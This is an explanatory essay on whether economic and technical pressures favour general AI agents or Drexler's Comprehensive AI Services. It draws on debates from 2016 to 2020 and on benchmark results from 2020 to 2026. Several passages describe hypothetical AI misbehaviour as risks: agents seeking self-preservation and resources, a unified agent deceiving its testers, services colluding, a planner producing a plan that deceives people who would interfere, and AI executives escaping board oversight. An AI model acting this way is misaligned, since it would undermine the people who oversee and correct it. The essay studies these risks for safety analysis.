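# Economic and technical pressure toward general AI, and the plausibility of Comprehensive AI Services

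## The 2019 question and Drexler's services model

Developers build or adapt a narrow artificial intelligence (AI) system for a single task or a small family of tasks, such as reading number plates. A general model is a single trained model that can do many unrelated tasks; the large language models behind chatbots are the familiar example. Researchers who study the long-term safety of AI also use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually to mean AI with at least the full range of human intellectual abilities. They disagree about whether AGI would be one all-purpose machine or a large collection of specialised systems that only together cover everything people can do.

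In October 2019 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, put this disagreement first in *Technical AGI safety research outside AI*, a list of 30 questions that he thought would probably need expertise from outside AI. He asked how strongly economic or technological pressures push towards very general systems rather than narrow ones, and how plausible it is that advanced abilities will come from a combination of many narrow services. The latter idea is Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), a model that Eric Drexler had published that January at the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford University. Ngo called the group of questions that includes this one "particularly vital" and thought academics from many backgrounds could make progress on it. Other questions on the list cover parts of the same problem, such as how well cognitive work divides into pieces and which tasks will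 attract the most economic pressure to automate.

Ngo's entry combines four separate questions, and the same technology can count as general on one but not on another. The first is whether developers train a model on a wide range of material or only on examples of the job it will do. The second is whether they sell a product that does many things or one thing. The third is whether a single system does a whole piece of work or several systems share it. The fourth is whether whoever gives the instructions sets a bounded task, with limits on its scope, time and resources, or an open-ended goal with no natural stopping point, such as maximising a company's value. A translation app that runs on a large language model has broad training but is a narrow product. A team of a hundred AI systems that runs a company for profit splits the work among many systems but has an open-ended goal.

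An agent is a system that chooses and takes a series of actions to reach a goal, and a unified agent is a single agent that can do nearly all cognitive tasks itself. Safety researchers care most about an agent's goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that agents with widely differing final goals would have reason to preserve themselves, acquire resources and improve their own abilities. A powerful agent with these aims could come into conflict with the people who built it. That danger is easier to avoid if the economy doesn't need unified agents with open-ended goals.

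### Services that build services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, defined an AI service as any AI capability that performs a task for a client, which may be a person or another program. He started from the research and development that produces AI, in which people design training algorithms, build benchmarks, search for better network designs and test the results. He argued that if AI can gradually come to automate any human task, it can also come to automate the tasks of AI research, and each advance then speeds up the next. He pointed to work from 2017 in which researchers had used machine learning to find better network designs and training procedures, though he expected that people would still define what the machines searched through for some time.

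In this loop, one system may propose a training method while another tests it, and the better methods go into the next generation of both without either having to rewrite itself. Drexler called this recursive technology improvement, to distinguish it from the older picture of a single agent that redesigns its own mind. The finished service stays separate from the systems that develop it. A translation service doesn't need to be able to design AI systems, and its developers can freeze it, test it and later replace it with a better version.

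A set of services that includes the development of new services can grow to meet whatever people ask of it, whereas any fixed set will lack something that somebody wants. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, his slides for a workshop in Puerto Rico that January, Drexler (2019) remarked that the C in CAIS does the work of the G in AGI, meaning that the growing collection has general ability and no single service needs it. The slides call the framework "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". Drexler was mainly forecasting how AI would develop, but he also recommended that developers keep to that path because he thought it safer.

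Services in Drexler's model can have knowledge beyond their own jobs. His favourite example was translation. A translator does better work if it knows some history, psychology, chemistry and engineering, and developers can supply that knowledge by training it on an indefinitely large body of text. The task is still bounded because it ends when the translation is done, and acquiring more computers or guarding against shutdown would only waste effort. CAIS is therefore compatible with broad training, and Drexler also expected some services to be broad products. His model is distinctive because it divides the work among many systems and limits their tasks.

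### How a request finds a service

A services model needs a way to send each task to a suitable service. Task decomposition means splitting a task into parts that separate systems can do, and an orchestrator is a system that assigns the parts and combines the results. Drexler explained how tasks could be matched to services by imagining a space in which every possible task is a point and similar tasks lie close together. Each service covers a region of this task-space, like a tile on a floor. Broad services are large tiles, and gaps between tiles are tasks for which no service yet exists.

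The picture has a concrete version. Neural networks routinely turn images, sentences or products into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, in such a way that similar things get similar vectors. Drexler suggested training networks to place tasks and services in one shared vector space. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For a task vector *q* and a service vector *k*,

similarity(*q*, *k*) = (*q* · *k*) / (|*q*| |*k*|)

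where *q* · *k* is the sum of the products of matching entries and |*q*| and |*k*| are the lengths of the vectors. The value is 1 when the two point in the same direction. For two random vectors in a space with many dimensions it is nearly always close to 0, so a score well above 0 indicates a real neighbour.

Suppose a geologist wants software to mark rocks and sand in photographs from a Mars rover. A service that interprets requests asks a few questions and encodes the answers as a vector. They describe a vision task on outdoor scenes on Mars, with labelled regions as output, at high resolution and with no need for speed. The search then compares this vector with those of the available services. A translation service might score 0.02, and one that labels photographs of deserts on Earth might score 0.8. If the desert service is good enough, the geologist can use it. If it is close but makes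 mistakes on Martian dust, it is a good candidate for fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts an existing model to a particular task.

If no tile lies near the request, it passes to services that train new networks on demand. These services cover much larger regions of task-space, but they are slow and expensive the first time they handle a request because they need data and computing time. Drexler placed still broader AI research systems behind them, which would try out different network designs, training algorithms and data sets. The resulting network becomes a new tile, so the next geologist gets an answer at once.

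Search was already fast enough in 2019. Drexler cited an algorithm that could pick out 100 near neighbours from more than ten million vectors in milliseconds on one processor, and the Chinese retailer Alibaba was already using it to recommend products across billions of items and customers. Getting good vectors is harder. A retailer can learn from what its customers buy, but matching tasks to AI systems would need a comparable record of which systems did well at which tasks. Drexler offered the shared space for tasks and services as a direction for experiments, and he thought the tile picture would be useful even if another method of matching worked better. The picture also bears directly on Ngo's question. Where matching works well, developers have less reason to widen any one model, because the size of a single tile does not limit how much floor the tiles cover together.

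### Why Drexler expected weak incentives for unified agents

Even if a collection of services could do everything that a unified agent can, somebody might still build the agent because it was cheaper or better. Drexler doubted this. He argued that customers want a particular product, such as a spacecraft design or a proof, and care about its quality, its cost and how long it takes, and that no single job requires every ability at once. He granted that scientific curiosity and long-standing ambition would draw people towards AGI, but he thought that the more powerful drives, including military and commercial competition, did not in themselves require it. His argument depends on the collection matching the agent on price and quality, because customers who care only about the service will buy it from an all-purpose system if that system does it better for less.

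Drexler's argument about quality is that knowledge divides into largely separate fields. Organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations have little to do with one another from day to day. People learn them in parallel, and the manager of a chemical plant can coordinate all four with a limited grasp of each. He expected machine learning to follow the same pattern. Transfer, in which training on some tasks improves performance on another, looked weak at the time, and researchers had trouble getting it even between similar video games.

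Drexler found further support in a 2017 translation system by Noam Shazeer and colleagues, in which a managing component sent fragments of sentences to a few small "expert" networks out of a pool of thousands. The experts all had the same design and came to specialise during training, without being assigned specialties. The arrangement allowed a thousandfold increase in the model's capacity. This shows that division of labour is useful, but Shazeer's team trained the managing component and the experts together, as parts of one model. Specialisation of that kind gives little reason to expect separate services from separate developers.

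Drexler also argued that cost favours specialised systems. Developers trying to reduce computing costs would remove whatever a task does not need, so an efficient translation system would be unable to plan a vehicle's route. One way to do this is distillation, in which developers train a smaller, cheaper model to imitate a larger one, often on a single task.

Separate components are also easier to check. Developers can test a vision component on its own, reuse it in other products once it proves reliable, and control what information reaches it. They can have one system propose a design and an independent one look for flaws. Drexler thinks such systems are less likely to collude as they become more numerous and differ more in their knowledge and roles. Testing a component inside a unified agent is harder because the agent's goals may give it a reason to deceive the testers. Buyers pay for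 reliability, so this is a commercial argument as well as a safety one, though a developer racing against rivals may give it less weight than Drexler did.

Many people who worry about AI expect competition to force humans to hand over control. Drexler thought this was true of fast, tactical decisions but not of strategy. In missile defence or high-frequency trading, a human who insists on approving every move will lose. Strategy is slower, and an AI system that can make an excellent decision can also offer a list of excellent options, from which a leader under pressure can choose quickly. American nuclear strategy, for example, went through decades of planning and revision, and it still provides for an immediate counterstrike. Leaders therefore give up little by keeping the final choice, and they avoid the risk that the system will pursue goals they do not share. This argument is persuasive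 for large, infrequent decisions but weaker for the thousands of middling decisions inside a big organisation, where a competitor could save the staff time spent reading through options.

### Forecasts and misreadings

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Ngo was sceptical of many of Drexler's conclusions. Drexler revisited the model in 2023, after large language models had changed the evidence. Several of his original claims are specific enough to check.

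| What Drexler expected | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| "Generality is a challenge, not a default" | Broad training gives a model wide abilities without separate work on each |
| Diminishing returns as developers stretch one system over the whole of human knowledge | Single models keep improving across unrelated fields as they grow |
| Developers get broad abilities best by combining focused components | One model, trained as a whole, outperforms the combinations |
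| Broad superintelligent services will precede, or readily could precede, superintelligent agents | Unified agents arrive first and could not easily have come later |
| Senior decision-makers keep their authority over strategy | Organisations that hand strategy to AI outcompete those that do not |

The expectation of diminishing returns matters most for Ngo's question because it concerns the technology itself rather than anyone's preferences. Drexler held it firmly, and found it difficult to imagine what it could mean for a single system to generalise across the full diversity of human knowledge. But he gave no figure for how soon or how steeply the returns would fall, and a model can be very general before it covers that full range.

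Drexler counted agents, such as self-driving cars, among the products that services would deliver, although readers sometimes take CAIS to predict a world without agents. An AI system that takes hundreds of actions in a row to repair a piece of software is a service in his sense, as long as the job is bounded. He objected to the unified agent that modifies itself and pursues its own goals in the world.

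Drexler thought that AGI would probably arrive "unless actively prevented", given how many people want to see it happen, and that comprehensive services would make it easier to build. He saw no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and he allowed that people might well create agents whose only purpose was to make as much money as possible. He claimed that nobody would need a unified agent to get the benefits of advanced AI, and that by the time one appeared, the world could already have powerful services with which to contain it. The existence of such an agent would not by itself refute him, but it would count heavily against him if developers found that they could not get the same work done as well, or as cheaply, without one.

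## The case for general systems and unified agents, 2016 to 2020

Between 2016 and 2020, several writers gave reasons to doubt that a collection of services could match a unified agent on quality and price. Some of their arguments are about agency (whether an AI system acts or only advises), and others are about breadth (how wide a range of tasks one system handles). An argument for building agents does not always support building one agent that does everything.

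### From tools to agents

The dispute over agency is older than CAIS. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that people could build very powerful AI as a tool. His example was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver to decide. An agent would do the same calculation but then carry out the best action instead of displaying it. Karnofsky observed that programmers could separate the calculation from the action in nearly all existing software, and he expected the same of AGI.

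The essayist Gwern Branwen disagreed in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which first appeared in 2016. Gwern argued that agents would displace tools for two reasons, one economic and one about intelligence. The economic reason is that a person who must approve each action slows everything down. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the size of the effect. If the person accounts for a share *h* of the time that a decision takes, then even an infinitely fast machine can speed up the whole process by at most

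maximum speed-up = 1 / *h*

If staff take up half of a trading firm's decision time, improving its algorithm can at most double its trading speed. A rival that removes staff from the process doesn't have this limit.

People can also make the decisions worse. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, weaker players were doing well by choosing among moves the program proposed. According to Gwern, from about 2007 human mistakes, including mouse slips, increasingly decided the games, and the players' useful work shrank mostly to preparing openings.

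The chess example is a problem for Drexler, who expected leaders to keep control by choosing from a list of excellent options, because their choice adds nothing once they can't tell which option is better. But chess players agree on what counts as winning, while a company's directors may disagree about what the company is for. When they do, a person's choice supplies something the program lacks. Gwern also granted that regulation and the fear of rare disasters, such as a hacker taking over a fleet of drones, might slow or stop the adoption of agents, though the pressure to adopt them would remain.

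The argument about intelligence is that a system learns better when it can choose what to learn from. Suppose a program has to find the point on a line where the correct label changes from "no" to "yes". If its examples fall at random, it needs roughly 1/*ε* of them to locate the point to within a fraction *ε* of the line. If it can choose which points are labeled, it can pick the middle of the remaining interval each time. Each label then halves the interval, so the program needs only about log₂(1/*ε*) examples. For an accuracy of one part in a thousand, it needs about 10 examples instead of about 1,000.

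Gwern extended the point to computation and tools. A network that can spend longer on difficult inputs gets more from the same amount of computation, and one that can consult a database doesn't have to store everything itself. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players, which brought it to professional level. It then became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that never occurred in the human games. A robot arm learning to grip objects is an even clearer case, because random movements almost never succeed. A recording of them therefore contains almost nothing to learn from, whereas an agent can keep refining its best attempt.

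Gwern added a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always decline to act, and it is then a tool. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when to decline, and it leaves out the resources needed to teach it this. Gwern acknowledged that such systems are harder to build and can need far more computing power to train.

"Action" in this argument includes even a network's choice of which part of a photograph to examine. Gwern and Drexler cite some of the same experiments, including work from 2016 in which Barret Zoph and Quoc Le designed neural networks by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error with rewards. Gwern took them as evidence that agency improves AI at every level. Drexler pointed out that the product of such training need not be an agent, and that the design task ends when the network is ready. Both descriptions are accurate.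 The argument about intelligence therefore supports building agents for bounded tasks, which CAIS allows, but only weakly supports building a unified agent with an open-ended goal. The economic argument is more of a problem for Drexler because it concerns who makes the decisions.

### Whether the work divides

Ngo conceded to Drexler in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* that services would probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before any single system could do nearly everything better than a human. For instance, a system might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them without understanding the law as they do. But he doubted that services would still be the best technology after that.

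He started from the fact that humans are the only known example of general intelligence and are individuals with open-ended goals. If AI progress comes mostly from trying many designs with a lot of computing power, much as evolution did, it may arrive at something similar. The analogy is suggestive but loose, because evolution selected for reproduction, while AI developers select for programs that make money or impress their colleagues, and those may well be services. Drexler had called it plausible that general intelligence requires human-like learning from open-ended experience, but he argued that developers could then extract the skills into compact systems that lack the goals.

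Ngo's more specific objection was that many tasks cannot be split into separate parts, and his example was writing his own critique. He had formed an overall impression of Drexler's ideas from conversations and reading. As he wrote, he constantly revised that impression and drew on a wide range of background knowledge. He could not see how one service could understand the idea while another wrote the essay, since the first would have to pass nearly all its knowledge to the second.

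Drexler preferred to start from the parts and ask what people could compose from them. Biomedical research, for example, already divides into developing techniques, running experiments, modelling biological systems, allocating money and reviewing proposals. This approach works well for projects that large organisations already carry out, because people have spent decades finding workable divisions, but less well for one person's thinking. Ngo's example of writing an essay is still a bounded task, so a single broad service could do all of it. The example gives developers a reason to make individual services broader, but it doesn't show that they need a unified agent.

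Ngo also argued that systems that learn their own internal divisions would outperform systems whose divisions humans design. In end-to-end training, developers train a system on the whole path from raw input to final result, and it learns the intermediate steps itself. Older image-recognition programs looked for edges and shapes that engineers had specified, and networks that learned their own features came to outperform them. Ngo thought an advanced AI might well have modules, but humans would not have chosen their functions and might not understand the information passed between them. If any useful module counted as a service, then each lobe of the human brain would be one, and a combination of such services could be dangerous in all the familiar ways.

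Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote a detailed summary of Drexler's report, agreed with Ngo about the direction of AI development. He expected structured collections of services to come first, because they need less computing power, but thought integrated systems would later outperform them at most tasks. He thought this had already happened in computer vision and language processing and was starting to happen in robotics.

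Drexler's report contains a partial answer. End-to-end training needs a final objective, and a system that holds conversations, drives cars and does AI research has many different ones. He also thought that training a component within a single application could leave gaps in what it learns. A system that learns about people only from driving may rarely see a child chase a ball, which is common on playgrounds, so a car would do better with a separate component trained more widely on human behaviour. The example supports separate components, but it also shows the value of learning from more than one task, which is part of the case for broad training.

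Ngo noted that people use most of the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services need the same faculties, it is cheaper to build those faculties once, in a single system. The savings are larger if that system learns new tasks as quickly as a person does, because nobody has to retrain it for each one.

In an email exchange with Shah, Drexler maintained that distant skills, such as organic synthesis and ancient Greek, probably have few direct links. He attributed this to the tasks themselves, not to the limits of human minds. Where skills do need to work together, he argued, any mechanism that could join them inside an agent could also join separate services. For example, developers could fine-tune two services together or let them exchange vectors that humans can't read.

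Shah suspected that human limits did explain the sparseness. He mentioned academics who make large contributions to one field with ideas from another, but admitted he did not know how to argue the point further. His objection to the joint mechanisms was stronger. The more closely developers integrate a set of services, the harder it becomes to tell what information each one has and what it is doing, so the collection performs better but loses some of the transparency that made it attractive.

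Both men could be right about transfer, because Drexler's argument is about the contents of different fields and Ngo's is about the faculties that people bring to all of them. A chemist's knowledge of reactions and a classicist's knowledge of verbs barely overlap, as Drexler said, but both people read, remember, reason and plan. One reader of the exchange proposed testing transfer directly by training one network to play a video game and another to translate Greek, connecting their inner layers, and seeing whether training strengthens the connections. Another suggested a compromise in which a single language service supplies a translator, a keyboard's autocorrect and several text classifiers, and each product sends its errors back to improve the shared service. Shah broadly agreed that there was a spectrum between separate services and a fully integrated system.

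### Who coordinates the services

Ngo summed up his objections as a dilemma: powerful services are hard to make individually safe, and weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

The first half of the dilemma is too general. A superhuman translator is powerful, but its task is bounded. Drexler compared specialisation to vehicle design, where the features that make a racing car fast also make it useless as a bus. Power becomes dangerous when a service plans over long periods and can act in many areas. Somebody might build such a service for the reason given in the second half, which is that a collection of limited services needs an orchestrator.

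Ngo thought that the orchestrator would need a broad understanding of the world and superhuman planning ability. It would also have to be trained on very long stretches of activity, because it would carry out complex plans and monitor the results. If it came to have goals of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue them. He expected Drexler to answer that the orchestrator would consist of bounded services, which returns the argument to how well work can be divided among such services. Shah agreed that the disagreement depended on this question. The dilemma is therefore strongest when applied to the orchestrator and has little force against most of the services below it.

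Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, described how easily the bounds might disappear. Drexler's model includes services that draw up long-term plans. Dai asked why someone couldn't connect one of these to a service that executes plans, and then connect both to the internet. If asked to cure cancer, the planner might produce a plan that involved deceiving anyone who would interfere, even though its own job ended with the plan. Shah replied that the danger would then be in the plan, which people or other services could check before it was carried out. But in Dai's scenario, someone in a hurry had removed that check.

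Dai's question also bears on Drexler's expectation that powerful services could be in place to contain unified agents before any appeared. If someone can quickly assemble an agent from those services, there may be no time to prepare defences. Shah's intuition was that long-term planning could be one of the last abilities to arrive, which would leave some time.

Efficiency gives people a reason to remove the checks. Ngo imagined a chief executive who can no longer improve on the strategy one AI system recommends or on how another carries it out. The company then has no reason to keep the executive, and its AI systems merge into one that makes decisions and acts on them. Its owners might well tell it to maximise shareholder value. According to *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

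Shah thought people would stay in charge of important decisions for longer than this suggests. The AI would do most of the thinking, so people wouldn't need much time to check its advice. He compared this to how he uses Google Maps: he nearly always follows its directions after making sure they don't lead down a closed road. Ngo answered that in such a company the AI would be the chief executive and the humans would be the board of directors, ready to stop it.

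A board has power, but it rarely uses it and learns about most decisions afterwards. This arrangement may satisfy Shah's condition that humans stay involved and still leave an AI system pursuing an open-ended goal from day to day. This is the most serious of Ngo's objections because it does not depend on how AI technology develops. The objection weakens Drexler's expectation that goals will stay bounded, but it does not favour one system over several, because a company's owners could give the same instruction to a unified agent or to a hundred cooperating services.

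### What generality costs

Drexler later noted in *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years* that OpenAI published its first paper on the language model GPT-2 a month after his report. Its much larger successor, GPT-3, followed in 2020. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to predict the next piece of text, but it could translate, answer questions and do many other language tasks fairly well. The question of generality could now be framed as whether one general model is cheaper to develop and run than a set of narrow systems that do the same jobs equally well.

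In an interview published as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, gave reasons to expect AI systems to be specialised. He pointed out that it was easier at the time to build a program that played a single Atari game well than one that played them all. He also noted that cells tend to be more specialised in larger organisms, as do workers in more complex economies. The interview came out in July 2020, but Garfinkel mentioned in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* that he had recorded it about a year earlier, before GPT-3 existed.

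After its release, Garfinkel listed several considerations in favor of general systems. One was scarce data. If there were a trillion Shakespearean sonnets, the best way to build a sonnet writer would probably be to train a model only on them. Shakespeare wrote 154, so it helps to train the model on English in general first and then fine-tune it on the sonnets. Similarly, training on other languages improves translation into languages with few written examples.

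A company may also not know in advance which tasks it will need done. If finding or building a narrow system for each new task is slow, a general model that can attempt anything is worth paying extra for. Coordination also takes effort, as when three people cooking a meal together have to decide who does what. A general language model is also easier to use, because a customer can describe a job in ordinary English instead of learning a different set of commands for each system. Garfinkel thought Drexler could answer the points about unforeseen tasks and coordination by supposing that automated research would become very good at creating and managing services, but he was unsure whether that answer was convincing in the long run.

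An invented example shows how these factors can be weighed against each other. Suppose that a narrow system costs $2 million to develop for each task and 1 cent each time someone uses it. A general model costs $100 million to train once, $0.1 million to adapt to each task and 3 cents per use. Both do the work equally well. For *N* tasks with *u* million uses each, the total costs in millions of dollars are

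narrow systems = *N* (2 + 0.01*u*)

general model = 100 + *N* (0.1 + 0.03*u*)

At 10 million uses per task, each narrow system costs $2.1 million. The general model costs $0.4 million per task on top of its training, which saves $1.7 million per task. Dividing the $100 million training cost by $1.7 million gives 58.8, so the general model is cheaper from 59 tasks on. Because the general model costs 2 cents more per use, the saving shrinks as use increases and disappears at 95 million uses per task. From that volume on, the general model can't recover its training cost, however many tasks it can do.

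Suppose instead that the developer distils the general model for each task at $0.5 million, rather than adapting it for $0.1 million, and that this lowers the cost per use to 1 cent. Both approaches then cost the same per use, and the general approach saves the developer $1.5 million per task at any volume. General training is therefore cheaper overall for 67 or more tasks.

| Uses per task | Tasks needed if customers use the general model directly | Tasks needed if the developer distils it for each task |
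|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 54 | 67 |
| 10 million | 59 | 67 |
| 50 million | 112 | 67 |
| 80 million | 334 | 67 |
| 95 million or more | Never cheaper | 67 |

Distillation becomes cheaper than adapting the general model directly once a task is used more than 20 million times. A developer could use the general model for many rare requests and small distilled models for the popular ones.

The tasks need not all belong to one company. A firm that sells access to a general model can divide its $100 million cost among thousands of customers, none of whom has close to 59 tasks. Drexler made a similar point about self-driving cars, where a manufacturer that trains one driving system for *N* cars divides the cost of training by *N*. Scarce data would raise the $2 million cost of each narrow system, which would favour general training further. The assumption of equal quality matters more than any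 of the prices, and in 2020 researchers had only begun to measure how general models compared with specialised ones.

On these assumptions, developers face strong economic pressure to train models broadly but much less to sell broad products. A developer could pay for one general training run and sell only distilled models, each for a single job. Drexler had expected cost to keep finished services focused, and under these assumptions it does, even though producing them cheaply depends on a general model.

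## General models against specialised ones, 2020 to 2026

GPT-3 let researchers test whether one general model could replace many separately built ones. Before 2020, a company that wanted software to sort customer complaints would usually collect thousands of labelled complaints and fine-tune a model on them. With GPT-3, the company could describe the job in a sentence, or write out a few sorted complaints followed by an unsorted one, and the model would continue the text with an answer. Nobody had to retrain it for each job. This counts against Drexler's expectation that generality would be "a challenge, not a default", because OpenAI had not worked on each ability separately. However, GPT-3 was often worse than models fine-tuned for a single task, so it was still unclear whether a general model could match their quality.

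### Drexler's review of his forecasts

In a 2023 review of his report, Drexler wrote that he had pictured specialised systems providing specialised services, and that language models were very different from anything he had anticipated. He had argued in 2019 that a unified agent would have to combine many unrelated functions, and that its advocates hid this complexity instead of explaining it. Language models showed how one system could have such a range of functions, which Drexler thought weakened his argument "significantly (but not decisively)". He also conceded that general agents might be easier to reach than he had thought, though he still knew of no persuasive argument that they would be more valuable than a collection of services.

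Drexler replied that "Generality facilitates specialization". A developer can turn a general model into a legal assistant or a programming tool by fine-tuning it on material from that field, or by writing a prompt that sets the context. Drexler argued that specialising a model this way makes it better at the job, cheaper to run and more reliable. He therefore still expected the narrow products of his 2019 model, but now expected developers to make them from general models.

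The revised view is more plausible but harder to test, since nearly any focused use of a general model now counts as a service. It still depends on adaptation being worthwhile. If each new general model does a job better than the specialised version of the previous one, developers have less reason to specialise.

Language models had acquired wide knowledge of the world by predicting text, without taking actions. This weakens Gwern's argument that the most capable systems will have to be agents, and it also made Drexler less worried about developers giving AI systems long, general training by trial and error in human-like environments. But reinforcement learning soon became central to progress again, including in programming and mathematics, where general models overtook specialised ones.

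### Competitive programming

Competitive programmers write short programs to solve puzzles, and a judge runs the programs on hidden test cases. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) compares a system that engineers tuned for these contests with a later model that had no such tuning. Both belong to a line of reasoning models that began with o1. A reasoning model is a language model trained through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before it answers.

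OpenAI built the tuned system, o1-ioi, for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school pupils. It continued o1's reinforcement learning on hard programming problems, then added a selection procedure designed by its engineers:

1. The engineers split each problem into the subtasks for which the judges award points, and the model wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask.
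2. The model wrote 256 random test inputs for each subtask, along with programs to check that the inputs were valid.
3. Software grouped together the programs that gave identical outputs on every input.
4. A scoring function ranked the groups, and the software submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the same limit that human contestants have.

OpenAI gave o3 the whole problem, collected 1,024 programs and submitted the 50 on which o3 had spent the most computation. OpenAI also tested the models on simulated contests from CodeForces, a website that gives programmers chess-style ratings.

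| System | CodeForces rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, with the extra training only | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, also rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi, with the full selection procedure | 2214 | 98th |
| o3, early version | 2724 | 99.8th |

On this kind of scale, a 510-point lead means o3 should finish ahead of o1-ioi about 95% of the time. At the IOI, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, near the middle of the field. OpenAI later gave o3 the same problems, and it scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360.

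The scores also show that o1-ioi often wrote a good program but failed to pick it out. Fifty of its programs chosen at random would have earned 156 points on average, and without the limit on submissions it would have scored 362.14. During training, o3 learned to check its own work, often by writing a second program that was slow but simple enough to trust and comparing the two programs' outputs. This result supports Ngo's argument for letting systems learn their own internal divisions.

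The lead of o3 over the specialised version of o1 is weaker evidence for breadth. OpenAI attributes it to more reinforcement learning, and o3 was also trained with far more computation than o1. The o3 in this comparison was not specialised, and a specialised version might well have beaten it, since specialisation had raised o1's rating by 541 points, about half the distance from o1 to o3.

But the general improvement was more useful commercially. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, o3 scored 22.8 percentage points higher than o1 without any strategy designed for that test. The selection procedure for the IOI depends on features of the contest, such as its published subtasks, that ordinary software projects lack.

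Engineered procedures can still help a developer that has only a weaker model. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025), from the chip company NVIDIA, describes a method that reached gold-medal level on the 2025 IOI with gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download. The method resembles the one OpenAI built for o1-ioi. The model writes many programs, and software groups them by behaviour, ranks them and submits the best in turn. Extra computation and engineering at the time of use can therefore make up for some of what a model lacks, though each answer costs more.

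### The International Mathematical Olympiad

In mathematics, the specialised systems of 2024 were much further from ordinary language models. Two of them, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together scored 28 points out of 42 in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school pupils. That was one point short of a gold medal (Google DeepMind, *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*, 2024).

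AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. Because people had written few proofs in Lean, DeepMind fine-tuned its general model Gemini to translate about a million problems written in ordinary language into it. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove each one, and it trained on every result Lean verified so that it could solve harder problems. AlphaGeometry 2 combined a language model with a program that deduces geometric facts by fixed rules.

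AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. Neither solved the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. People had to translate the problems into formal language by hand. Some solutions took up to three days, whereas pupils have two sessions of four and a half hours.

These narrow systems already relied on a general model, Gemini, which prepared AlphaProof's training problems and was the basis for AlphaGeometry 2's language model. This fits Drexler's point that generality makes specialisation easier. It is also a small example of AI services building other services, as he describes.

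A year later, DeepMind used a general model. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reported that it solved five of the six problems, for 35 points. It read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the time limit for pupils. Its Deep Think mode explores several possible solutions in parallel and can combine them before answering. An experimental OpenAI model also solved five problems, without tools or internet access. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison) reproduces a statement by the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who credited "general-purpose reinforcement learning" and more computation while answering, not methods specific to the contest.

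Breadth alone can't explain these results, because other general models did much worse. Gizmodo reported that researchers gave the 2025 problems to publicly available general models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4. None scored more than 13 points, and a bronze medal required 19. The winning models must have done better mainly because of how the companies trained them and how much computation they used on each problem.

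DeepMind had also specialised its model somewhat, giving it extra reinforcement learning on theorem-proving, a curated collection of good solutions and some hints about how to approach IMO problems. Its entry is best seen as a general model with a layer of specialisation on top, the arrangement Drexler described in 2023. By Wei's account, OpenAI's entry relied less on such help and is the better evidence for general methods.

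The general approach also worked for programming. Breuer (2025) reported in *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached gold-medal level in a university programming contest two months after the IMO. It solved one problem that no university team solved. AlphaProof could not have entered the contest because it produces only proofs in Lean.

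Formal systems still have one clear advantage, which is that a program can check their proofs. Google DeepMind noted in 2024 that models working in ordinary language can produce plausible but wrong steps, whereas Lean accepts only proofs that follow its rules. The company continued to develop its formal systems after the 2025 result. A customer who needs certainty might use a general model to find a proof and a narrow program to check it. The program can be narrow because checking a proof doesn't require knowing how it was found.

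### Protein design

General models have also come close to specialised ones in protein design, though they still depend on specialised models for part of the work. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein can attach to. Designers often choose a shape first, then look for an amino acid sequence that will fold into it. RFdiffusion, a specialised model from 2023, generates the shapes.

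On 24 November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general models could design both protein shapes and sequences using reasoning and code. In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to attach to five human proteins. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, GPT-6.2 proposed the shapes, but a specialised model, SolubleMPNN, chose the sequences, and two others, Boltz-2 and ESMFold2, screened the candidates. The company Onava then made and tested 322 designs, of which 35 (10.9%) attached to their targets. Every target had at least one success, but 18 of the 35 were for the same target.

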